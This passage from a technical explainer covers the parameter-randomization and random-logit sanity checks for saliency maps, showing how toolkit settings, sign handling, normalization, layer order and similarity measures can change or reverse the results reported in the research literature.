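| Distribution of new weights | No argument | Not set | No argument in the metric |
| Random seed | 42 | Not set | 42 |
| Similarity measure | Not part of the generator | Spearman | Spearman |
| Normalization | Not part of the generator | On | No such step listed |
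| Absolute values | Not part of the generator | Not set | No such step listed |
| Result | A series of altered models | A curve over the layers | One average over the images |

The generator's default order is top-down, but the metric that calls it can request another order, so the values in the first column may not be the defaults of the complete test. Quantus advises users to check a metric's settings by calling its get_params function, which is safer than assuming that a tutorial or helper function uses the same values.

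The tutorial turns normalization on, but this shouldn't affect its result because it uses Spearman correlation. A user who copied the tutorial and changed only the similarity measure to SSIM might not realize that normalization now affects the result.

The tutorial and Xplique's default use the same similarity measure, but the tutorial randomizes layers from input to output, while Xplique starts at the output and stops after a quarter of the layers. Their scores therefore measure different things. Setting Quantus to top-down order and taking the value a quarter of the way along the curve would bring the two scores closer. They could still differ because of the random weights, how layers are counted or how signs are handled.

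According to its README, Quantus counts each configuration of a metric as a separate metric in large evaluations, which reflects how much the settings matter. A top-down test with Spearman correlation and a bottom-up test with SSIM would therefore count as two metrics, even though they share a name.

### Changes between releases

Quantus has also renamed the test. The tutorial uses the class name ModelParameterRandomisation, while the 2025 README lists the metric as MPRT, so older code and papers may use a different name. Quantus' online documentation has a page under the old module name.

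Other changes could affect scores or the way users read them. The notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* cover the earlier versions, and Quantus' *Releases* covers several of the later ones:

- Version 0.2.0 made the library reject settings it didn't recognize. Before that, it could overlook a misspelled setting, so a user might have thought they had changed the layer order when the default was still in force.
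- Version 0.3.0 changed the default normalization and fixed bugs in the normalization functions.
- Version 0.3.2 added a first draft of normalization by the average squared value.
- Version 0.5.0 added two variants of the test, SmoothMPRT and EfficientMPRT. EfficientMPRT replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes.
- Version 0.5.1 restored a warning for the original test, which an earlier version had dropped.
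- Version 0.6.0 adapted several functions, including Spearman correlation, to process many maps at once.

Before version 0.3.0, the default scaled positive and negative values separately, so a map of $(4, 2, -1)$ became $(1, 0.5, -1)$, and its weak negative value looked as strong as its largest positive one. The new default divides every value by the largest absolute value, which gives $(1, 0.5, -0.25)$.

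Both versions leave the order of the pixels unchanged, so switching between them wouldn't change a Spearman score, but it could change an SSIM score or a distance. The bug fixes in the same release might have changed other results, so an unexplained difference between scores from before and after version 0.3.0 may not come from the new default.

The developers tested version 0.6.0 by comparing the old and new outputs of the five faithfulness metrics they had converted, using 30 random runs per sample. The parameter randomization test wasn't one of them, but there is little reason to expect that test's scores to have changed, since a Spearman correlation should be the same whether the computer processes the maps one at a time or in batches.

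The warning restored in version 0.5.1, as printed in the tutorial, says that the result is likely to depend on the similarity measure and the layer order, and that normalizing maps or taking absolute values may distort the information in them. It doesn't mention the seed, the distribution of the new weights or how the software counts layers, and users can switch it off.

Quantus' developers ask users to note the release version so that others can reproduce their work. They also caution that the researchers who proposed the metrics have not checked the library's implementations, which may differ from the published methods. A Quantus score may therefore differ from one in the 2018 paper because of the code as well as the settings.

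## How does the random logit test work?

The random logit test compares an image's explanation map for its own class with its map for a randomly chosen class. If a gazelle photo's maps for "gazelle" and "teapot" are nearly identical, neither can explain why the network chose one class over the other.

The test comes from *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), which studies modified backpropagation methods. These methods pass a score back from the output to the pixels, as the gradient method does, but with different rules. They include Guided Backpropagation, several versions of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT.

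### Maps that barely depend on the class

Sixt and colleagues used a six-layer network for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used 200 validation images. For the random logit test, they used SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class.

SSIM was very close to 1 for most of the modified methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest, including DeepLIFT. In one example, a version of LRP on VGG-16 produced maps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same image. After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference between them had an L1 norm of only 0.000371.

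The explanation lies in what happens on the way back through the layers. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one version of LRP share a rule that passes back only positive contributions. Each backward step multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole pass multiplies them by a product of such matrices. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under conditions that fully connected layers meet, a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank 1:

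$$C\approx c\,\gamma^{T},\qquad Cv\approx c\,(\gamma^{T}v)$$

Here $v$ is the vector that selects the class at the output, $c$ is a fixed pattern and $\gamma^{T}v$ is a single number. The class affects only that number, so changing the class can make the whole map brighter or darker, or flip its sign, but can't move the highlights to different pixels. Normalization then removes the difference in brightness.

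A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units and the same backward matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

One class starts as $(1,0)$ and the other as $(0,1)$. After one layer they are $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$, and after two they are $(0.61,0.39)$ and $(0.52,0.48)$. The gap between them shrinks by 70% at every layer. After ten layers, both are about $(0.571,0.429)$ and differ by less than 0.00001.

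Sixt and colleagues tested the theory by replacing the relevance scores at a late layer with random vectors and propagating them back toward the input. For nearly every modified method, the vectors converged to almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT didn't converge because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, but it did once they removed that feature. The basic version of LRP, which equals gradient×input on many ReLU networks, didn't converge either, so a results table that lists only "LRP" omits the important detail of which version was used.

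Guided Backpropagation needs a separate explanation because it discards negative gradients at each ReLU, which makes the backward pass nonlinear, but the outcome is similar. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applied it to photographs containing several kinds of object and compared the maps for different classes present. After conversion to black and white, the maps agreed on almost every pixel. They differed mainly in the size of their values, a difference that normalization removes.

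A later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), argues that earlier theories describe these methods' behavior but can't predict new behavior. It interprets the maps as representing the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each input. The maps might therefore be useful for some purposes, but a user still couldn't tell the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog".

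Sixt and colleagues also ran the parameter randomization test starting from the last layer, and the methods split into the same two groups as in the random logit test. Their theory predicts this, because choosing another class changes the vector that enters the backward pass, and randomizing the last layer has much the same effect. When one of these methods fails both tests, the second failure therefore adds little new evidence.

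They also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers. Guided Backpropagation still failed in their experiments, but its maps change more than the original result indicated.

### The packaged test

In the notation of the parameter test, the score for one image is

$$q=\rho\big(\Phi(f,x,y),\,\Phi(f,x,y')\big),\qquad y'\neq y$$

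The toolkit computes one map for class $y$ and another for a different class $y'$ drawn at random, then compares the two. This takes only two maps per image and doesn't require finding or re-initializing any layers.

Sixt and colleagues explained the correct class, and Xplique's *Random Logit Metric* page also starts from the true class. DFKI says Sixt and colleagues compared the top predicted class with a random class. The two versions differ only on images the network misclassifies.

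Quantus lets users choose the similarity measure, which its tutorial sets to SSIM, while Xplique always uses SSIM. The tutorial sets the number of classes to 1,000, whereas Xplique takes it from the labels, which must have one column per class. Anyone who copied the tutorial's 1,000 for a ten-class network could request maps for classes that don't exist. Xplique draws the other class with a default seed of 42. The tutorial doesn't set a seed, so it uses Quantus' default.

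The libraries also cite different papers as the source of the test. Quantus cites Sixt and colleagues. Xplique quotes the abstract of the 2018 sanity-checks paper, in which Adebayo and colleagues reported that some methods are independent of the training data and the model's parameters. The random logit test changes neither, so the quotation fits the other randomization tests better.

### Why there is no passing score

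The Quantus tutorial runs the test on gradient maps from a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes. It prints 20 SSIM scores, which run from about 0.28 to 0.82 and average 0.52. The notebook loads only 17 images, so the scores probably come from an earlier run. All 20 scores use the same method, network and settings, and differ only in the image and the two classes compared.

A cut-off of 0.5 would pass 12 of these images and fail eight. A cut-off of 0.9 would pass all of them and separate the two groups that Sixt and colleagues found. But they didn't propose a cut-off, and the gap they observed might disappear with other methods or networks. Noise in the maps also affects SSIM, so a shared cut-off would treat methods that produce smooth maps differently from those that produce grainy ones.

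More fundamentally, nobody knows what the score should be. Two classes may legitimately depend on some of the same pixels, and the correct amount of overlap varies with the image and the pair of classes. A score of 0.6 could be too high for "airplane" and "barbell" but too low for "terrier" and "poodle".

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, set a threshold for a related test. They compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two most likely classes. A method passed if a significance test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. This threshold is lenient, as they say, because two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only 5% on average.

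Even with a fixed threshold, whether a method passed depended heavily on the network. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but not on ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. It also failed on DenseNet-201 when Williamson and colleagues computed the maps at the final normalization layer instead of the final convolutional one. Three other methods changed from pass to fail in the same way. Describing any of these methods as class-sensitive without naming the network and the layer would be misleading.

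### With two classes, the sign can decide the result

A network with two classes gives the clearest example of how settings can reverse the result. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever raises one must lower the other by the same amount:

$$p_1(x)+p_2(x)=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{\partial p_2}{\partial x}=-\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial x}$$

If the explained outputs of a two-class model are probabilities, the gradient maps for the two classes are exact negatives, because evidence for one class is evidence against the other. For example, if the map for "cat" is $(0.6,-0.3,0.1)$, the map for "dog" is $(-0.6,0.3,-0.1)$, and their Spearman correlation is −1. But if the code takes absolute values, both maps become $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ and the correlation is 1, so the same explanations appear completely insensitive to the class.

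SSIM can mislead here even when the maps keep their signs. Suppose a window of the first map has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The same window of the opposite map has mean $-\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the covariance is $-\sigma^2$. The formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,-a)=\frac{(-2\mu^2+c_1)(-2\sigma^2+c_2)}{(2\mu^2+c_1)(2\sigma^2+c_2)}$$

When the variance is much larger than $c_2$, the result is close to −1 if $\mu$ is zero. If $\mu^2$ is instead much larger than $c_1$, both factors are close to −1 and their product is close to 1, so exact opposites can receive almost the same SSIM score as identical maps. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 before the comparison would avoid this, because both means would then be positive.

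The test's score can depend on whether the explained outputs are logits or probabilities, so a tester should report which they used. In a two-class network, adding the same input-dependent quantity to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes both logits' gradient maps. For example, if the logit maps are $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$, their Spearman correlation is −1. If the added quantity has a gradient of $(10,20,30)$, the maps become $(11,19,30)$ and $(9,21,30)$, and the correlation is 1.

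### What a high score can mean

A high score may occur because the method's explanations don't depend on the class, as Sixt and colleagues found for most modified backpropagation methods, but it can also have other causes.

The classes may share evidence. A network might recognize both terriers and poodles partly by the muzzle, in which case a good map would highlight the muzzle for both. ImageNet has roughly 120 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so for a photograph of a dog, about 12% of random draws will pick another breed, while every draw will pick another breed if the dataset contains only dog breeds. Scores from the two datasets wouldn't be comparable, even with the same software and settings.

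One object may also dominate the image. If a gazelle stands in front of a plain sky, changing the gazelle's pixels may affect the "teapot" score more than changing the sky. An unsigned gradient map could then correctly highlight the gazelle for both the "gazelle" and "teapot" classes. Multiplying the gradient by the input can exaggerate the similarity between the two maps, as it does in the parameter test.

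A low similarity score can also be misleading. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the distance between maps for two classes and found that Deep Taylor Decomposition sometimes produced almost identical maps. In other cases, one class had a negative logit and its map was entirely zero, which made the distance large even though the method had not found different evidence for the two classes.

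Contrastive versions of LRP and Excitation Backprop compare classes within the explanation, for instance by subtracting one map from another. According to Sixt and colleagues, this makes the maps more sensitive to the class but does not fix the convergence problem.

### Choosing the other class

Drawing several classes for each image would show how much its score depends on the draw. Ten draws would take 11 maps per image instead of two. The extra draws would help most with individual scores, since an average over many images already includes many draws. If scores in a larger sample varied as much as the 20 scores in the tutorial, the average over 200 images would have a standard error of only about 0.01.

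Repeated draws could also help separate the possible causes of a high score. If a method's maps don't depend on the class, they should be nearly identical for every pair of classes. Similarity should instead be higher for related classes than for unrelated ones if the score is high because classes share evidence. A single average would hide this pattern, so a tester would need to plot the scores against a measure of how closely the classes are related.

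Another option is to choose a distant class deliberately. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) compares the maps for the classes in which the network has the most and least confidence, because these classes usually depend on different features. MindSpore, Huawei's deep learning framework, includes a metric of this kind in its XAI library. The metric needs no random draw or seed. It computes the correlation $r$ between the two maps and reports $(1-r)/2$, so higher scores are better.

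*There and Back Again* (2020) made the same comparison on VGG-16, using 1,000 ImageNet images and Spearman correlation. Guided Backpropagation and Excitation Backprop scored close to 1, while the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop came closest to 0. Grad-CAM and some signed gradient methods had negative scores, apparently because the network had learned to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the other.

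These sources disagree about negative scores. *There and Back Again* treats scores closest to 0 as best, while *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* accepts scores near or below 0. In the two-class case, the correct signed gradient maps have a correlation of −1, which supports the second view.

The choice of class may also explain why Grad-CAM's results differ so much between studies. On VGG-16, its maps for the most and least likely classes were negatively correlated. On the closely related VGG-19, Williamson and colleagues found no evidence that the overlap between its maps for the two most likely classes was below 50%. The studies also used different similarity measures, which may explain part of the difference.

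None of these studies compares random, similar and distant classes on the same images and methods, or reports how much the scores vary across repeated draws. Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet-201 with five random seeds and found that the ranking of methods stayed the same, but they compared the two most likely classes each time. How much a random logit score depends on the classes drawn is still an open question, though a toolkit could measure this with little effort.

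## Which settings can reverse the result of the parameter test?

Researchers have studied the settings of the parameter test far more closely than the choice of class in the random logit test. The same explanation method can pass or fail depending on whether the tester keeps the signs of the values, which layers get new weights, which similarity measure is used to compare the maps, and what task the network performs.

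### Signs and shared zeros

The dispute began with a workshop paper that came before the main 2018 paper. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights gave explanations much like those of trained networks, both visually and numerically. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, attributed the result for their method to two choices in the analysis.

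One choice was to take absolute values before comparing the maps. Suppose a five-pixel map is $e$ for the trained network and $\hat e$ for the randomized one:

$$e=(0.9,\ 0.5,\ 0.1,\ -0.2,\ -0.6),\qquad \hat e=(-0.8,\ 0.4,\ 0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.7)$$

From lowest to highest, the pixels of $e$ have ranks $(5,4,3,2,1)$ and those of $\hat e$ have ranks $(1,4,2,3,5)$. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 34, so the Spearman correlation is

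$$1-\frac{6\times 34}{5\,(5^2-1)}=-0.70$$

With absolute values, both maps have ranks $(5,3,1,2,4)$ and their correlation is 1.00. Randomization changed the first pixel from the strongest evidence for the class to the strongest evidence against it, but a tester who discards the signs would conclude that nothing changed.

The other choice was to include the black background of the MNIST digits. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels zero whatever the weights are, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical image. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute values are unrelated, the Spearman correlation for a large map is about

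$$\frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2}$$

The rank correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly simulated random vectors and also got a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were shared zeros. The effect disappears when the tester keeps the signs, because the zeros then fall in the middle of the ranking.

They then tested Integrated Gradients on a small convolutional network and 50 MNIST images. After randomization, the same method had three very different scores:

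| Comparison | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, pixels that aren't black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The middle score stops at 0.4 because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the image. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied MNIST images by random vectors, the absolute values of two such products had an average correlation of 0.424. A tester should therefore expect a score of about 0.4 on these images even if the gradients have become completely random. A critic could still object that part of the map comes from the image rather than the model.

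Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper hadn't shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy. In their main paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported Spearman correlations with and without signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless says the 2018 tests used unsigned maps, which fits the workshop paper better than the main one.

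Keeping the signs can make the test too easy. In the 2018 results on Inception v3, the signed correlations for the gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients were indistinguishable and fell to about zero almost immediately. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues saw the same drop for Integrated Gradients after randomizing only the output layer. A score that reaches its minimum at the first step can't show whether a method depends on any of the layers below.

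Signed scores can also describe a different map from the one viewers see. Many heatmaps show absolute values, so a viewer may see almost the same picture before and after randomization even though the signed correlation is zero. Sundararajan and Taly attribute this to the display and recommend showing positive and negative values separately. Until displays change, it makes sense to test a map in the form people will use. Hedström and colleagues take absolute values for saliency and SmoothGrad, keep only positive values for Grad-CAM, and leave the signs unchanged for the other methods.

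### Normalization

Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1. Later authors describe the formula differently, some as division by the largest absolute value and others as min-max scaling, but both formulas depend on the map's most extreme pixel values.

Binder and colleagues object in the supplement to their paper that extremes are unstable. The largest of many draws from a normal distribution keeps growing as the number of draws increases, whereas the average stabilizes. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels with a typical size of 1 and a maximum of 4. If randomization changes one pixel to 40 and leaves the rest unchanged, dividing each map by its maximum makes every other pixel ten times smaller in the randomized map than in the original, so the two maps look very different.

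They prefer to divide by the square root of the second moment (the average squared value). In the same example, the new pixel raises this divisor from 1 to about 1.08, so the other pixels' values shrink by only 7%.

Min-max scaling also distorts signed maps because it moves zero. The map $(-1,0,1)$ becomes $(0,0.5,1)$, while $(-0.2,0,1)$ becomes about $(0,0.17,1)$. The middle pixel has no importance in either map, but scaling gives it different values. Binder and colleagues preferred the second moment to the standard deviation for a similar reason. The standard deviation measures distance from the map's mean, which has no particular meaning in these maps, while zero means that a pixel contributed nothing.

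Their argument for scaling by the second moment is statistical. They don't run the same test with both kinds of scaling, so it isn't clear how often the choice would change a result. They also note that their scaling is unsuitable for displaying maps because the values have no fixed range.

### What randomizing the top layers leaves intact

Binder and colleagues doubted the parameter test because it disagreed with a faithfulness test. Using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), they blurred the 30 regions that each explanation method scored highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in this test than the gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients, but worse in the top-down parameter test with SSIM. LRP also beat the gradient methods in the blurring test on MSCOCO,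 a dataset of everyday scenes.

The disagreement alone doesn't show which test is at fault. Blurring removes edges, so even an edge detector might do well in the faithfulness test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the test produces somewhat implausible images and that its results depend on how the tester alters them. Their main argument is about what happens inside a network with randomized top layers. They write such a network as

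$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers with random weights $\theta_R$. They give three reasons why a good explanation might change only partly.

**Irrelevant pixels stay irrelevant.** If the unrandomized early layers $\phi$ don't respond to a pixel, later layers can't either, so a correct map should give that pixel zero relevance before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept a VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. In LRP maps for three photographs, faces, a fish's outline and a golf ball stood out before and after randomization, while a lake and grass stayed blank.

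Three photographs are only an illustration, but the effect on the score could be large. If 30% of the pixels were zero in both maps and the rest had unrelated absolute values, the formula for shared zeros would give a correlation of 0.65. In practice, $\phi$ probably responds at least slightly to most pixels, so those pixels would have small values instead of zeros and the effect would be weaker.

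**Large activations continue to dominate.** An activation is the output of a unit in the network. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron that receives a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, where every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. They give the neuron random weights from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. When the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

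$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

where $|X_L|$ and $|X_S|$ are the numbers of activations in the two sets. With equal numbers and $K=10$, this is about 3%. With four times as many small activations as large ones, it is still only about 6%. Regions of the image that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore probably continue to drive the output, even though the output itself has changed. In the supplement, estimates from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 were also low.

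The proof covers a single neuron, and its extension to whole networks rests on the LRP and Guided Backpropagation maps examined in the paper. The proof also requires an explanation method that gives more importance to larger contributions. The paper proves this property for gradient×input, Shapley values (which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the others) and one version of LRP, but not for the plain gradient. Within a single neuron, the gradient for an input depends on the weight and not on the size of the activation, so this argument gives little reason to expect gradient maps to stay the same.

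**Skip connections bypass randomized layers.** Each block in a ResNet adds its result to a copy of its input, which travels along a skip connection with no weights to randomize. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and plotted all 1,000 logits before and after, the two sets were clearly correlated. The LRP map barely changed when they randomized one convolution in the last block, because the part of the explanation that passed through the skip connection stayed almost the same. A method could have scored better here only by misrepresenting a network that hadn't changed much.

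This third experiment is evidence about independent randomization, where the output layer keeps its trained weights. Top-down randomization replaces the output layer first. Hedström and colleagues found that this first step reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 to about 0.001, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The network may still respond most strongly to the same regions of the image as before.

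The workshop paper had already suggested that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture strongly shapes them. Adebayo and colleagues treated this as a weakness of the explanation methods, whereas Binder and colleagues treat much the same observation as a weakness of the test. Which view is right depends on what the user wants to know. The map may be a correct account of the randomized network, but a user who wants to know what the upper layers learned can't find out from a map that looks the same after those layers are randomized.

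This matters most for settings that randomize only the layers nearest the output, such as Xplique's default, because they leave the lower features and their dominant activations in place. A method with only positive values, such as Grad-CAM, might get a high similarity score because the network still responds to the same regions. A signed method might score close to zero in the same run, since new weights in the output layer are enough to randomize the signs. The difference between the two scores could come mostly from the methods' sign conventions. Randomizing every layer would remove the remaining trained features.

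Even a fully random network still has its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a very simple network that slides one 3×3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient for the pixel at position $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $l$ is the output, $w$ holds the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of active units differs, and so does the gradient. Edges can therefore appear in the map whatever the weights are.

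### Starting from the input instead

Binder and colleagues suggest that bottom-up randomization might partly solve the problem, because it destroys the strongly activated features first. Hedström and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using SSIM and second-moment normalization. Accuracy fell to chance after the first step in both orders, but the maps changed faster in bottom-up order. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+, a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, had seemed almost insensitive to the weights in top-down order. Their maps changed much more in bottom-up order, and the gap between methods narrowed.

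They also found that new weights in the first layer disrupted the explanations of both an intermediate layer and the output. New weights in the last layer disrupted only the explanation of the output, and did so less than new weights in the first layer.

The ranking of methods changed only slightly between the two orders. Hedström and colleagues suggest that other problems, such as SSIM's sensitivity to noise, still influenced the ranking. They say bottom-up randomization needs further empirical validation. Two of them, Weber and Lapuschkin, had helped propose it.

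Better scores for every method don't show that the new order is more accurate, because nobody knows how much the maps should have changed. Bottom-up order can also miss failures. A method that depended only on the first layer's weights could pass at the first step and keep passing. Top-down order would reveal this failure, because the method's maps would stay the same until the randomization reached the first layer. Since the two orders reveal different failures, a tester who can run both will learn more than from either one alone.

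As other remedies, Binder and colleagues propose comparing only pixels to which the lower layers respond, or subtracting the part of an explanation that passes through skip connections. Testers would have to adapt either one to each architecture, so a toolkit would lose the original test's main advantage, that it works on almost any network.

### Why noisy maps score well

The choice of similarity measure raises a more basic problem, because common measures give their best scores to maps that have nothing in common. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. They consider patches from two random maps $A$ and $B$, with fixed means and a covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ that isn't negative. The expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and that minimum is no higher than

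$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2}$$

The proof relies on SSIM being a product of two factors. The first compares the patches' means and can't exceed 1 in absolute value, since $2|\mu_A\mu_B|\le\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. The covariance appears only in the second factor, whose numerator is $2\sigma_{AB}+c_2$. At zero covariance, this numerator equals the small constant $c_2$, so if both variances are 0.05 and $c_2$ is 0.001, SSIM is at most 0.01.

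The theorem excludes negative covariance because it could bring the absolute SSIM even closer to zero, but random maps would still score very well. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps, where a larger difference counts as better, so switching to them doesn't solve the problem. Unrelated maps with means near zero have an expected mean squared difference of 2. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that value, which they regard as a possible sign of noise.

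Gradient maps from deep ReLU networks are noisy because the gradient can change abruptly between nearby inputs. Researchers call this shattering. To see how it affects the score, suppose each map is the sum of a signal $s$ and separate noise, and randomization leaves the signal completely unchanged. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the maps is then

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

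where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the signal and $\sigma_n^2$ that of the noise. If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, the correlation is 0.2. If it has a quarter of the variance, the correlation is 0.8. The noisy method looks far more sensitive to the weights, even though the signal hasn't changed in either case.

A low score can therefore mean that the explanation responded to the weights, that it was noisy, or both. Binder and colleagues warn that anyone who tunes an explanation method to lower its score may end up with a noisier version. The 2018 comparison with pure noise supports reading a high score as real similarity, but it can't establish why a score is low. Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT are attempts to deal with this problem.

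The method for drawing new weights can also add noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, for which lower is better, while randomizing an Inception network from the top down. For Integrated Gradients, average infidelity over ten images was 2.8 with the trained network and reached 12.7 million partway through. They think the new weights made the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, and they note that the effect depends on how the tester draws the weights. They used Xavier initialization, a common rule that scales random weights to the size of the layer. Adebayo and colleagues drew much smaller weights for some of their networks, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Neither paper reports how the scale of the weights affects the similarity scores.

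Two measures can also give opposite results for the same pair of maps. In the Inception experiment, SSIM for Integrated Gradients stayed high as the randomization progressed, while signed Spearman correlation was near zero. The method would therefore probably fail the test under SSIM but pass it under the correlation. SSIM is sensitive to the shapes that the input image leaves in the map, while the signed correlation mostly reflects the change in signs.

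### The task and the model

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the result can also depend on the network's task. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background. A trained network should rely on the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to it, because there is nothing else in the image. The maps for the two networks could then be similar and both be correct. The same may happen with ImageNet photographs, which often have one centered object.

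Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both how the trained network turns out and which images the tester explains, so it can make the choice between trained and random weights appear to have no effect. They propose averaging over tasks $t$ that could have produced the image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S$ is the explanation method, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. If all the tasks are ordinary ones, such as recognizing digits, this is the same comparison Adebayo and colleagues made.

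They then designed tasks for which a trained network should look at something a random network wouldn't single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided Backpropagation's maps for complete digits now differed clearly from those for a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object mattered for the task.
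- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label always coming from the first of two groups of classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network highlighted both pictures.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed the parameter test on these tasks. This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights, since a method that ignored them couldn't have produced different maps for the same image. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and relied on example images rather than similarity scores. Their results also don't help with ordinary photographs, where Guided Backpropagation's maps for a trained network can still be hard to tell from those for a random one.

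Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared images with text by testing Inception and BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. For images, the maps made without the multiplication looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM was almost half as high. With the multiplication, the outline of the image stayed visible.

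For text, both versions changed as soon as the output layer was randomized, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. BERT represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the importance values across the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values tend to cancel out in the sum, so little of the input's structure remains.

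They conclude that explanations are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. However, they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text, which weakens the comparison. They also computed Spearman correlation, and its median was near zero for both. The contrast between text and images may therefore be due as much to the measure as to the type of data. Their advice to compare maps with and without the multiplication is still useful because it shows how much of a score comes from the input itself.

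### A pass-or-fail check or a ranking?

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they want testers to use the score only as a yes-or-no check for whether randomization has any effect. In a 2022 preprint of their paper, they argued only against using the score to choose between two methods that both pass. In the 2023 version, they reject using it to distinguish between methods at all.

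The evidence supports them on rankings. Suppose Guided Backpropagation has an SSIM of 0.6 after randomization and the gradient has 0.1. The gradient might score lower because it depends more on what the network learned, but the gap could also come from noise in the gradient or from trained features in the lower layers that only Guided Backpropagation preserves. The two scores are not enough to tell these causes apart.

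The test's yes-or-no result depends less on these settings, at least when it is used to find methods that ignore the weights completely. An edge detector, for example, would fail with any layer order and normalization, whether or not the attributions keep their signs.

The faults can still affect the yes-or-no check. Absolute values made the two maps in the five-pixel example look identical, so the check would wrongly indicate that randomization had no effect. A random attribution would wrongly pass. Testers can catch the first error by also comparing the signed maps, and the second by running the method twice on the unaltered network.

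A check that requires only some change in the explanations is also very easy to pass. Hedström and colleagues found that every tested method's explanations changed to some degree under randomization, so all the methods passed, including Guided Backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018. A stricter check would need a cut-off for how much change is enough, and the right cut-off depends on how much the randomized network still relies on the same pixels as the original, which the similarity score doesn't measure.

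## Are Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT more reliable?

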